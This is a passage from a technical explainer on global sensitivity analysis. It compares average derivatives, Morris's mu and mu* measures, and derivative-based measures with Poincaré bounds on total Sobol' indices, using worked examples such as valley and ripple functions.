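Complete cancellation requires the positive and negative slopes to balance exactly, which is rare outside made-up examples. The function $(x-c)^2$, with $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$, shows how cancellation grows as the minimum, $c$, moves from the edge of the range to the centre. The average derivative is $(1-c)^2 - c^2 = 1-2c$, and the variance is $\tfrac{1}{180} + \tfrac13(\tfrac12-c)^2$. A straight line of slope $b$ has variance $b^2/12$, so we can compare the average derivative with the slope of a line that has the same variance as the curve.

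| Bottom of the valley, $c$ | Average derivative | Slope of a line with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

With $c = 0.25$, the effect is already non-monotonic because the output falls over the first quarter of the range, but the average derivative is only 11% too low. It is 39% too low at $c = 0.4$ and zero when $c$ is at the centre. A non-monotonic effect therefore does not always cause a large error, because the size of the error depends on how nearly the falls and rises balance.

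If the valley in the three-input example were off-centre, say $8(x_2-c)^2$, its average derivative would be $8(1-2c)$, against 1 for $x_1$. Ranking by average derivative would then place $x_2$ below $x_1$ for any $c$ between about 0.44 and 0.56, even though $x_2$ contributes more than four times as much variance as $x_1$ throughout that interval. Real models seldom have a valley at exactly ½, but modellers often centre an input's range on their best guess. If they have already tuned that guess to minimise a cost or error, the bottom of the valley will tend to be near the middle of the range.

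### Two ways for a slope to change sign

In the valley, the slope changes sign as $x_2$ itself changes. With an interaction, the sign of one input's slope can instead depend on the value of another input. The derivative of $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2-\tfrac12$, which does not depend on $x_1$. As $x_1$ increases, the output rises in a straight line if $x_2$ is fixed at 0.9 and falls in a straight line if $x_2$ is fixed at 0.1. The effect of $x_1$ is monotonic at every fixed $x_2$, but its average derivative is zero because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

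The ANOVA decomposition separates these two cases. When the inputs are independent, averaging the output over all inputs except $x_i$ leaves $f_0 + f_i(x_i)$, so for a uniform input $w_i = f_i(1) - f_i(0)$. In the valley, $f_2$ is large but takes the same value at both ends, so $w_2 = 0$. In the product, $f_1$ is zero everywhere, and $x_1$ affects the output only through the interaction term, which does not contribute to $w_1$.

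Machine-learning researchers call a graph of $f_0 + f_i(x_i)$ a partial dependence plot, and Klyne and Shah describe the average derivative as that plot's average slope. The plot would show the valley as a U. For the product, the plot is flat, so the analyst would need to draw a separate curve for each of several settings of the other inputs. These individual curves, which Scholbeck and colleagues list among the usual tools for interpreting a model, would form an X.

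There is also a numerical check, which is to compute $f(1,\mathbf{z}) - f(0,\mathbf{z})$ at random settings $\mathbf{z}$ of the other inputs, using two model runs per setting. This difference is always 0 in the valley, but in the product it equals $x_2 - \tfrac12$ and varies between −½ and ½, which can only happen if the inputs interact. Many models will have both problems. For example, $8(x_2-x_1)^2$ is non-monotonic in $x_2$, and its turning point, $x_2 = x_1$, depends on $x_1$.

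An analyst who knows that the output turns at $x_2 = \tfrac12$ can fix the ranking by replacing $x_2$ with its distance from ½, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The effect is then monotonic, the average derivative is 2, and $x_2$ correctly ranks above $x_1$. Transforming $x_1$ alone cannot work for the product, because the average effect of $x_1$ is zero at every value of $x_1$.

### What a large average derivative proves

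The average derivative does give some reliable information about importance. Kucherenko and Song prove that if $x_i$ is normal, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\,w_i^2}{D} \le S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$$

where $D$ is the output variance. The proof is short:

1. Let $u_i$ be the sum of all the ANOVA pieces that involve $x_i$. The other pieces don't change with $x_i$, so $f$ and $u_i$ have the same derivative with respect to it. The mean of $u_i^2$ is $D\,S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$.
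2. By Stein's identity, $\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\,w_i = \mathbb{E}[(x_i-m)\,u_i]$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the right-hand side is at most $\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\cdot D\,S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$.
4. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(x_i)\cdot D$ gives the bound.

The two sides are equal when $u_i$ is a straight line in $x_i$ alone. By Stein's identity, the left-hand side is the squared correlation between the input and the output. A strong correlation proves that an input matters, but an input can also matter when its correlation is zero.

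Suppose the inputs of the three-input example were normal, with the same means and variances as before. The lower bound for $x_1$ would be 0.085, which is exactly its total index. For $x_2$ the bound would be 0, although its total index would be 0.91. For $x_3$ it would also be 0 to any practical precision, and its total index would be 0.005. An analyst could safely conclude that $x_1$ has some importance but could not tell $x_2$ from $x_3$. (Squared derivatives give an upper bound that would help.)

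This guarantee does not carry over to uniform inputs. The function $x_3^{100}$ has an average derivative of 1 and almost no variance, and higher powers have the same average derivative with even less variance. Kucherenko and Song derive other lower bounds for the uniform case. One multiplies the derivative by a power of $x_i$ before averaging, which gives more weight to slopes near the top of the range, so the two sides of a symmetric valley no longer cancel. In the three-input example, the best whole-number power is 13, which gives a lower bound of 0.23 for $x_2$. This is far below the true index of 0.80 but enough to prove that $x_2$ matters.

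These bounds are often weak. In a six-input test problem called the Hartmann function, the best lower bound for the most important input was 0.036, while its true index was 0.482. The bounds can also take more computation than the total indices. With finite differences, Kucherenko and Song count $N(3n+1)$ model runs for both of their lower bounds and only $N(n+1)$ for the total indices. An analyst with enough model runs to compute the bounds for a uniform input could often compute the total index instead.

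A large $\sigma$ with a small $\mu$ is a more practical warning that slopes may have cancelled, because it needs no extra model runs. It does not prove cancellation, since the derivative of $x_3^{100}$ is never negative but has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7.

A small $\sigma$ relative to $|\mu|$ is more conclusive. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of slopes with the opposite sign to the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$. If $\sigma$ is a third of $|\mu|$, that share is at most 10%. The bound holds for the true mean and standard deviation, not for estimates from four trajectories. An analyst who has kept the individual elementary effects can also count the positive and negative ones.

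### When zero is the right answer

Economists and medical statisticians often report average derivatives, and they have a good reply to the charge that these averages hide things. The average derivative correctly answers the question of how the average outcome will change if everyone's treatment changes by the same small amount. Rothenhäusler and Yu pose this question in *Incremental Causal Effects* (2019), using the examples of a slight rise in taxes across a population and a slight rise in pay for a ride-sharing company's drivers.

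Suppose $x_2$ is the dose of a drug and the output measures symptoms. Symptoms are mildest at a dose of ½, and half the patients take too little while half take too much. If every dose rises by 0.01, some patients' symptoms change by as much as 0.08, but the average across all patients changes by only 0.0008. A health service that can only raise everyone's dose therefore has almost nothing to gain, as the average derivative of zero correctly indicates.

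The dose still matters, because giving every patient a dose of ½ would reduce the average of this part of the output from 0.67 to 0.

Rothenhäusler and Yu also argue that the effect of a small shift is easier to estimate. In hospital records, patients with severe symptoms seldom receive a low dose, so a comparison of high and low doses has to extrapolate. Estimating the effect of a small shift requires only comparing similar patients on similar doses. They prove that for a normally distributed treatment, under further conditions, the average derivative is at least as easy to estimate, per unit of dose, as the difference between two fixed doses. These advantages matter when data are scarce or treatment was not random, but much less in sensitivity analysis, where the modeller can run the model at any setting.

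Few policies move everyone by the same amount. *Structural Representations and Identification of Marginal Policy Effects* (2025) shows that the average effect of a small policy change is found by multiplying each person's derivative by the rate at which the policy moves their treatment, then averaging the products. Derivatives that average to zero can therefore still give a nonzero average effect. For example, a policy might move every patient a small fraction $t$ of the way towards a dose of ½. It raises doses where the slope is negative and lowers them where it is positive, so symptoms fall in both groups, at an average rate of 1.33 per unit of $t$.

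Hines and colleagues object to this defence because an analyst doing exploratory work may have no particular intervention in mind, so it is unclear which shift the average should describe. This is usually the case in sensitivity analysis. A modeller who wants to know which of 100 uncertain parameters deserve better measurements does not plan to increase every possible value of a parameter by 0.01. The defence holds for those who want to report average effects, but it does not justify using the average derivative to measure importance.

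### Forward differences and local averages

Scholbeck and colleagues accept that averaging can cancel effects of opposite sign and so falsely suggest that an input has no influence. One of the two changes they propose is to replace derivatives with forward differences, which they call forward marginal effects. They object that people read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, which can be badly wrong when the function is curved. In one of their illustrations, the error is almost as large as the true change. A forward difference gives the function's exact change over the chosen step.

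Forward differences can describe individual predictions more accurately than derivatives, but they also cancel in the average. With a step of 0.25, the effect of $x_2$ in the three-input example rises from −1.5 at a starting point of 0 to 1.5 at 0.75, and the average is 0. Starting points above 0.75 would take the input out of its range, which is a separate problem. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a quadratic relationship between −5 and 5, and the forward effects became irregular as soon as a step of 1 crossed the upper limit.

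A single forward difference can also miss a valley between its two endpoints. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore pair it with a non-linearity measure, modelled on the $R^2$ of regression, which compares the function along the step with a straight line between the endpoints. For example, a step in $x_2$ from 0 to 1 has a forward effect of 0. The line between its endpoints fits the valley much worse than a flat line at the valley's mean height, so the analyst would see from the measure that the 0 does not mean the function is flat along the step.

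Their second change deals with cancellation. They argue against summarising a non-linear function with a single average and instead use a regression tree to divide the input space into regions with similar effects, then average the effects within each region. For $x_2$ and a step of 0.25, a split at 0.375 separates the negative effects from the positive ones, and the two regional averages are −0.75 and 0.75. For the product $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$, the tree would have to split on $x_2$ to separate the effects of $x_1$. The input on which the tree splits therefore helps to distinguish an output that changes direction as one input varies from an interaction in which another input reverses the effect.

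The drawback is that each input now has several scores, and how many it has depends on the function. The valley needs two regions, but the ripple in $x_3$ changes direction forty times, so separating its rising and falling slopes would take 41. Regional scores suit an analyst who wants to explain how a handful of inputs affect a prediction. A modeller with 100 parameters to sort still needs a single number for each one, calculated so that falls don't offset rises.

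## Absolute values and the revised measure μ*

The simplest way to stop rises and falls from offsetting each other is to drop the signs before averaging. Campolongo and colleagues proposed this for elementary effects, the slopes that Morris's method measures over a large step:

$$\mu_i^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|EE_i\right|\,\right]$$

In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, the elementary effects of $x_2$ on the four-level grid are −2.67 and 2.67, so $\mu$ is 0 but $\mu^*$ is 2.67. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1 and 0.13 under both measures, so $\mu^*$ ranks the three inputs in the same order as the total Sobol' indices. Even a single trajectory of four runs gives this order, because each input's effects are all the same size on this grid.

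Morris's own safeguard was to plot $\sigma$ against $\mu$. That becomes unwieldy when a model has several outputs, since each needs its own plot. Campolongo and her co-authors wanted a single number that could rank inputs. They considered squaring the effects but preferred absolute values because a few extreme effects distort the average less.

### Reading the three numbers together

$\mu^*$ doesn't show the direction of an input's effect. An input with a score of 2.67 could always raise the output, always lower it, or raise it in some places and lower it in others. $\mu$ comes from the same model runs, so the analyst can report both. If $|\mu|$ equals $\mu^*$, every sampled effect has the same sign. If $\mu$ is near zero and $\mu^*$ is large, effects of opposite sign nearly cancel.

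mogp-emulator's *Example* shows the first pattern. The test function is $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_2\sin(x_3)$, plus a fourth input that does nothing, and the output never falls as any input rises. With four trajectories, $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ agree for every input.

A worked example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) shows the second. It applies the method to a six-input g-function, the product of V-shaped factors described earlier, using four trajectories (28 runs). The last column below gives the exact total indices, calculated from the function's formula.

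| Input | μ | μ* | σ | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | −0.130 | 1.760 | 2.049 | 0.796 |
| $x_4$ | −0.004 | 1.185 | 1.370 | 0.220 |
| $x_2$ | −0.078 | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.012 |
| $x_6$ | −0.004 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| $x_1$ | −0.006 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.0003 |
| $x_5$ | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.0002 |

Ranking the inputs by $\mu^*$ gives the correct order. Ranking them by the size of $\mu$ would put $x_4$ in a tie for last place, although it is the second most important input. The gaps between the scores are much narrower for $\mu^*$ than for the total index, because doubling an effect doubles $\mu^*$ but quadruples the variance. An input with a tenth of the largest $\mu^*$ may account for only about a hundredth as much variance as the top input.

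The measure $\sigma$ is easier to misread. Its high values here come mostly from the falling and rising arms of the V. Saltelli and colleagues take them as evidence that interactions play an important role, but by the exact formula all the interactions together account for only about 3% of the variance.

Campolongo and her co-authors make a related mistake when they say that a low $\mu$ with a high $\mu^*$ means the sign of an input's effect depends on the values of the other inputs. The sign may depend on them, but for $x_2$ in the three-input example it depends only on $x_2$.

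Some analysts use the ratio $\sigma/\mu^*$ to classify inputs. *Identifying Key Parameters in Building Energy Models*, a 2024 study of Uruguayan houses, uses bands suggested by Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, which label an input almost linear below 0.1, monotonic from 0.1 to 0.5, almost monotonic from 0.5 to 1, and non-monotonic or strongly interacting above 1. These labels are rough, since the function $x^{100}$ increases throughout $[0,1]$ and has no other input to interact with, but its ratio is about 7 in the small-step limit. Comparing $\mu$ with $\mu^*$ is a more direct check for reversals.

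### The 2007 tests

Campolongo and her co-authors compared $\mu^*$ with total indices on two functions. The first was Morris's 20-input test function. They estimated the total indices with 21,504 model runs and computed $\mu^*$ twice, once with the same number of runs (1,024 trajectories) and once with 210 runs (ten trajectories). Plotted against each other, the two measures did not form a straight line, but inputs with larger total indices clearly tended to have larger $\mu^*$. $\mu$ agreed less well with the total indices.

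The second was a g-function with 12 inputs, for which they knew the exact total indices. They computed $\mu^*$ with 6,656 runs and again with 130. Cancellation left most of the inputs close together near $\mu = 0$, whereas $\mu^*$ separated them and performed very well even with 130 runs.

They then applied the method to a chemical model of dimethylsulphide, a gas from ocean plankton that may affect the climate. The model had 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs, and each run took one to five minutes. Ten trajectories took 570 runs, or about 10 to 48 hours of computing. To check the result, they calculated the joint share of the variance due to the 14 inputs ranked lowest overall. It was below 1% for all five outputs, so a modeller could safely fix those inputs.

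This last test is good evidence that $\mu^*$ works for screening, which only requires separating the negligible inputs from the rest. Ranking inputs of similar importance is harder. The paper shows how to compute $\mu^*$ for a group of inputs that move together. In one such test, three groups had total indices of 0.436, 0.393 and 0.429 but $\mu^*$ scores of 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4, which put the second and third groups in the wrong order.

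Both test functions also change slowly compared with the step. Each V in the g-function changes direction only once, and most inputs of Morris's function enter linearly. The tests therefore give little idea of how $\mu^*$ behaves when an output oscillates quickly.

### Total travel: what the small-step limit measures

As the step shrinks, each elementary effect approaches a derivative, and Sobol' and Kucherenko prove that $\mu^*$ approaches the mean absolute derivative:

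$$\mu_i^* \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right]$$

For a uniform input on $[0,1]$, integrating the signed slope gives the output's net change between the two ends of the range, while integrating the absolute slope gives the total amount the output rises and falls. The mean absolute derivative is this total, averaged over the settings of the other inputs.

We can read it off the three-input example without any calculus:

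- The output rises by 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so its travel is 1.
- It falls by 2 and then rises by 2 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, so its travel is 4.
- Each of the twenty waves in $x_3$ rises and falls by 0.2, which is 0.4 per wave and 8 in all.

The mean absolute derivative therefore ranks $x_3$ first and $x_1$ last, even though $x_3$ contributes the least variance, at 1%. Taking absolute values does give $x_2$ a nonzero score, whereas the signed averages for the three inputs were 1, 0 and 0.

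But travel depends on how many times the output swings as well as how far. A ripple of $k$ full waves with amplitude $A$ has a travel of $4kA$ and a variance of $A^2/2$. If the ripple in $x_3$ had 2,000 waves of amplitude 0.001, its travel would still be 8, but its variance would fall from 0.005 to 0.0000005.

The average derivative and the average absolute derivative together show how much the output rises and falls as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Half their sum is the total rise, and half their difference is the total fall. For $(x-\tfrac14)^2$, the average derivative is 0.5 and the average absolute derivative is 0.625, so the output rises by 0.5625 and falls by 0.0625. An analyst with both averages can see that the reversal is small.

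When inputs don't interact, an input with low travel can't contribute much variance. If the output travels a distance $T$, it stays within an interval of width $T$, so the variance from that input is at most $T^2/4$. This bound can fail when inputs interact. Suppose an input has a slope of 100 in 1% of the settings of the other inputs and no effect in the rest. Its mean absolute derivative is 1, the same as that of $x_1$, but it contributes 100 times as much variance. Sobol' and Kucherenko noted in 2009 that nobody had formally proved a link between $\mu^*$ and the total index, although the two often gave similar rankings.

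### How the step changes the ranking

The four-level grid gave the correct order only because its step was coarse. A step of ⅔ in $x_3$ crosses 13⅓ waves, but the elementary effect depends only on the outputs at the two ends. These differ by at most 0.2, so the effect is at most 0.2/(⅔) = 0.3, however steep the ripple. The total index is insensitive to fast oscillations for the same reason.

Large steps also have a weakness, because slopes of opposite sign cancel within a step before the analyst takes the absolute value. If the starting points are spread evenly over all the values that leave room for the step, $\mu^*$ for $x_2$ is $4(1-\Delta)$, which shrinks towards zero as the step grows. The table shows both effects.

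| Step Δ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.96 | 7.4 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| 0.025 (half a wave of $x_3$) | 1 | 3.9 | 5.1 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| ⅔ | 1 | 1.33 | 0.16 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |

Any step between about 0.13 and 0.75 ranks the inputs correctly here. At a step of ⅔, $\mu^*$ for $x_2$ is 1.33. It is 2.67 on the four-level grid because that grid uses only the two most extreme starting points. With only two levels, the step is the whole range, and $\mu^*$ for $x_2$ is exactly zero.

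An analyst doesn't usually know where that window lies, or whether a fast oscillation is unimportant. For example, $\cos(3\pi x)$ has a variance of ½, six times that of $x_1$. At the four grid levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, it equals 1, −1, 1 and −1. Morris's recommended step pairs 0 with ⅔ and ⅓ with 1, so each step connects two equal outputs. Every elementary effect is therefore zero, and so are $\mu$, $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$. This is called aliasing, where sampling at regular intervals fails to detect a wave that repeats at the same interval.

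The French atomic energy commission (CEA) warns about this case in *The Morris screening method*, a page of its software manual, which calls the recommended step potentially dangerous in very few cases. Exact aliasing is rare, but near-aliasing can also cause misranking. On a six-level grid, where the step is 0.6, $\mu^*$ for $\cos(3\pi x)$ rises only to 0.56, which would still place it below $x_1$.

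*Identifying Key Parameters in Building Energy Models* (2024), for example, includes the direction a house faces among its 14 inputs. The recommended step would turn the house by roughly 180°. For most of the houses, energy use repeated about every 180° because of where the windows and exposed walls were, so that step could have hidden the input's effect. The modellers anticipated this and used a step of one grid level for that input. Orientation then ranked among the five most influential inputs for all four types of house.

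They could do this because they understood the physics. An analyst without such knowledge can repeat the design with a different step and see whether any $\mu^*$ changes sharply. For $\cos(3\pi x)$, a step of ⅓ gives effects of −6, 6 and −6, so $\mu^*$ jumps from 0 to 6. The implementation in R Documentation uses a default step of one level, so it would detect this oscillation.

Outputs that vary much more between trajectories than the elementary effects can explain are also a sign that the step has missed an effect, and checking for this requires no extra model runs. For example, if $\cos(3\pi x)$ were the whole model, no step would change the output within any trajectory, yet the output would be 1 on some trajectories and −1 on others.

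### Levels and trajectories

The usual choice is four levels and ten trajectories. Saltelli and colleagues trace it to earlier experiments in which it produced valuable results. They advise against adding levels without adding trajectories, since many levels would then go unexplored. With Morris's step, $p$ levels form $p/2$ pairs, so ten trajectories give each pair about five effects if there are four levels, but fewer than two if there are twelve. Saltelli and colleagues also prefer an even number of levels, because an odd number makes it impossible to sample all the elementary effects with equal probability.

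For non-uniform inputs, the levels are quantiles of the distribution. A normal input has no finite value at quantiles 0 and 1, so the analyst has to cut off the tails or use the midpoint of each probability band.

Designs close to the default remain common. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which tests a simulator of human physiology, uses four levels, a step of ⅔ and 20 trajectories for seven inputs. Several modellers have found that ten trajectories are too few.

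The Uruguayan study is the most thorough of these checks. It used 400 trajectories with 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels for each of four house types, for a total of 96,000 simulations. The rankings still shifted a good deal up to 100 trajectories and appeared to settle at about 200, with 12 levels. That takes 3,000 runs per house, compared with 150 for ten trajectories and 10,000 or more in comparable studies using Sobol' indices. The study ranked inputs by their distance from the origin on a plot of $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$, so part of the instability may come from $\sigma$.

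Menberg, Heo and Choudhary, in *Sensitivity analysis methods for building energy models*, also found that the usual Morris score can be unstable. According to the Uruguayan study, they repeated a ten-trajectory design ten times, saw large differences in both $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$, and judged the method reasonable from about 120 trajectories. As an alternative, they took the median effect, which gave robust results with small samples. However, an input that affects the output in only 40% of settings has a median effect of zero, so the median misses its influence.

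A model of blood-cell production during severe infection shows how unstable $\mu^*$ can be. In *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection*, Bailey-Feliciano, VanVeckhoven and colleagues (2025) ran the Morris method three times to find which parameters prolong a chronic infection. One parameter, which sets how well the system withstands tissue damage, had $\mu^*$ values of 7.0, 0.88 and 2.19. The first value was among the ten highest, so they included the parameter in a Sobol' analysis of 14 parameters, where it had by far the lowest total index, 0.0032. Some of the estimated first-order indices in that analysis were negative, which is impossible for the true values, so those estimates were noisy too.

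The large values of $\sigma$ explain the disagreement. In the first run, $\sigma$ for this parameter was 61, almost nine times $\mu^*$. The standard error of $\mu^*$ is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$, so estimating $\mu^*$ to within 10% would take about 7,700 trajectories. The ratio is this high when most effects are close to zero and a few are very large, so the estimate of $\mu^*$ depends on how many of the very large ones the sample includes.

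This suggests comparing $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$ with the gaps between the $\mu^*$ scores before trusting their order. For the smooth functions in the 2007 tests, ten trajectories may well be enough. Noise in the model's output is a separate problem, because it inflates $\mu^*$ even for an input that has no effect.

Two years after introducing $\mu^*$, Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009) offered a replacement for models with strong interactions. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* describes a design whose runs also give accurate variance-based measures once the sample is large enough. An analyst whose screening study needs hundreds of trajectories can then keep the runs and go on to estimate the total indices.

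### Over-correction

Even with exact values and no fast oscillations, taking absolute values can tilt the ranking towards non-monotonic inputs. Compare a linear input, $bx$, with a centred quadratic one, $a(x-\tfrac12)^2$, where both inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $a$ and $b$ are positive:

1. The linear input has a mean absolute derivative of $b$ and a variance of $b^2/12$.
2. The quadratic input falls by $a/4$ and rises by $a/4$, so its mean absolute derivative is $a/2$. Its variance is $a^2/180$.
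3. The quadratic input therefore ranks higher whenever $a > 2b$.
4. At $a = 2b$ its variance is $b^2/45$, which is only 12/45, or about 0.27, of the linear input's.

μ* therefore ranks a quadratic input too high when it contributes between 27% and 100% as much variance as the linear input. If the coefficient 8 in the three-input example were 2.5, $x_2$ would contribute 42% as much variance as $x_1$, but its mean absolute derivative would be 1.25, compared with 1 for $x_1$.

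The two halves of the valley cover the same outputs, so the second adds as much travel as the first without widening the range. Each further reversal makes the comparison less fair. A sine with one full wave overtakes the linear input at 37.5% of its variance, and one with twenty waves at about 0.1%. (Squared derivatives over-correct in the same direction.)

A finite step reduces the tilt because some of the valley's rise and fall cancels within each step. With Morris's recommended step, the threshold depends on the number of levels.

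| How the analyst computes μ* | Share of the linear input's variance at which the quadratic overtakes it |
|---|---|
| Small-step limit | 0.27 |
| 4 levels, Δ = ⅔ | 0.60 |
| 12 levels, Δ = 6/11 | 0.90 |
| Very many levels, Δ close to ½ | 1.07 |

A fair comparison would have a threshold of 1, so with Morris's step on a fine grid, the comparison of these two shapes is almost fair. This is specific to a centred quadratic. For $\cos(4\pi x)$, which repeats every half unit, the same step of ½ gives a $\mu^*$ of zero.

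## Squared derivatives and the bound they give on the total index

Squaring a slope removes its sign, just as taking the absolute value does, but it also gives a proven link to the total Sobol' index. An input's derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) is its mean squared partial derivative:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Kucherenko and Song trace measures of this kind to a short 1995 paper by Sobol' and Gershman. In 2009, Kucherenko and three colleagues introduced $\nu$ and coined the acronym DGSM, and Sobol' and Kucherenko proved the link to the total index.

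In the three-input example, $f = x_1 + 8(x_2-\tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, the derivative for $x_1$ is always 1, so its mean square $\nu_1$ is also 1. The derivative for $x_2$ is $16(x_2-\tfrac12)$, with mean square $256/12$, or about 21.3. The derivative for $x_3$ is $4\pi\cos(40\pi x_3)$, with mean square $8\pi^2$, or about 79.

Squaring also fixes a problem that absolute values have with interactions. The earlier input with a slope of 100 in 1% of the settings of the other inputs, and no effect in the rest, has the same mean absolute derivative as $x_1$. Its $\nu$ is 100 times as large, in proportion to the output variance it contributes.

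### How sign changes enter the score

The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Applied to the derivative, this gives

$$\nu_i = w_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the average derivative. When positive and negative slopes cancel, $w_i$ shrinks, but the spread between them adds to the variance term. For $x_2$ the average derivative is 0 and the variance of the derivative is 21.3, so the whole score comes from the second term. For $x_1$ the whole score comes from the first.

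The variance term can be large even when the slope never changes sign. For the rising function $x^{100}$, $\nu$ is 50.3, of which only 1 comes from the square of the average slope.

Morris's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ already give the mean squared elementary effect, which approaches $\nu$ as the step shrinks. It equals $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, the squared distance of a dot from the origin on his plot of $\sigma$ against $\mu$. On the four-level grid, this squared distance is 1 for $x_1$, 7.1 for $x_2$ and 0.017 for $x_3$. Some analysts, as in the Uruguayan housing study, measure the distance on a plot of $\sigma$ against $\mu^*$ instead. This counts sign changes twice, so the squared distance for $x_2$ doubles to 14.2.

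Sobol' and Kucherenko regard the mean absolute derivative and $\nu$ as equivalent in practice, since an analyst computes both from the same derivatives. They see an advantage in $\nu$ because it gives an upper bound on the total index even when the analyst doesn't know how steep the function can get.

### The bound for uniform inputs

If $x_i$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $D$ is the variance of the output, then

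$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 D}$$

The bound follows from a Poincaré inequality, which limits a function's variance to at most a constant times its mean squared derivative. For a uniform input, we can prove the inequality by writing the input's effect as a sum of cosines.

1. Fix the other inputs, and let $u(x)$ be the sum of the ANOVA pieces that involve $x_i$, as a function of $x_i$ alone. It averages to zero and has the same derivative as $f$.
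2. Write $u(x) = \sum_{k\ge1} c_k\sqrt2\cos(k\pi x)$. The functions $\sqrt2\cos(k\pi x)$ each have a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The variance of $u$ is therefore $\sum c_k^2$.
3. Expand the derivative in sines. Integration by parts gives the coefficient of $\sqrt2\sin(k\pi x)$ as $-k\pi c_k$, because $\sin(k\pi x)$ is zero at both ends of the range and the end term vanishes.
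4. The sines have the same two properties as the cosines, so the mean squared derivative is $\sum \pi^2k^2c_k^2$.
5. Since $k$ is at least 1, this is at least $\pi^2\sum c_k^2$, which is $\pi^2$ times the variance of $u$.
6. Average over the other inputs. The variance of $u$ becomes $D\,S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}$ and the mean squared derivative becomes $\nu_i$. Dividing by $\pi^2D$ gives the bound.

The two sides are equal for $\cos(\pi x)$, a single half-wave across the range, so no smaller constant would work for every function.

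In the proof, each cosine contributes $c_k^2$ to the variance and $\pi^2k^2c_k^2$ to $\nu$, so $\nu$ gives a fast oscillation much more weight than a slow one of the same height. The bound equals the true index times the average of $k^2$, with each cosine weighted by its share of the variance.

| Input | ν | Upper bound | Total Sobol' index | Bound ÷ index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.23 | 0.188 | 1.22 |
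| $x_2$ | 21.3 | 4.9 | 0.801 | 6.08 |
| $x_3$ | 79.0 | 18 | 0.011 | 1,600 |

About 99% of the variance of a straight line is in the $k=1$ cosine, so the bound for $x_1$ is close. The valley in $x_2$ has no $k=1$ part, because it is symmetric about the midpoint and $\cos(\pi x)$ takes opposite values on the two sides. The expansion of any such symmetric effect starts at $k=2$, so the bound is at least four times the true index. For the g-function, whose factors are V-shaped, the bound is 4.86 times the true index for every input.

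### Screening

A total index can never exceed 1, so the bounds of 4.9 for $x_2$ and 18 for $x_3$ are uninformative. The bound of 0.23 for $x_1$ is more useful. Total indices always add up to at least 1, so those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ must add up to at least 0.77.

The bound is most useful for screening. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) suggests treating an input as unimportant if its bound is below a threshold such as 5%. Freezing such an input at a random value would introduce an average error of at most twice the threshold, or 10% of the output variance in this example.

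An input that fails the test may still be unimportant, so a large $\nu$ alone does not show that an input is important. The ripple in $x_3$ contributes only 1% of the variance, but its bound is far above the threshold. If the ripple had one full wave instead of twenty, with the same height, its variance would be the same but its bound would be 0.045, and the analyst could safely fix $x_3$.

Sobol' and Kucherenko do prove a lower bound that uses the smallest slope instead of the average. If the slope is at least $c$ in size everywhere, the total index is at least $c^2/(12D)$. But a continuous slope that changes sign has to pass through zero, so for a non-monotonic effect $c$ is 0 and the result is empty. (A lower bound based on the average derivative fails for such effects in a similar way, because of cancellation.)

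The guarantee applies to the true $\nu$, but the analyst has only an estimate. For the input with a slope of 100 in 1% of settings, a sample of 100 random points has a 37% chance of missing those settings, and the estimated bound would then be zero. According to Roustant and colleagues, industrial studies typically use between 100 and 1,000 points.

With reverse-mode differentiation, the bounds for all inputs take about as much computation as six model runs per point. For 100 inputs and 1,000 points, that is about 6,000 runs, compared with 101,000 for finite differences.

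### Constants for other distributions

For an input with any other distribution, the bound has the form

$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} \le \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{D}$$

where $C_i$, the Poincaré constant, depends only on the distribution of $x_i$. It can't be smaller than the variance of $x_i$, since the bound has to hold for a straight line. The last column of the table shows how far the bound overstates the index of an input with a linear effect.

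| Distribution of the input | Poincaré constant | Variance | Constant ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.173 | 0.167 | 1.04 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.101 | 0.083 | 1.22 |
| Double exponential | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

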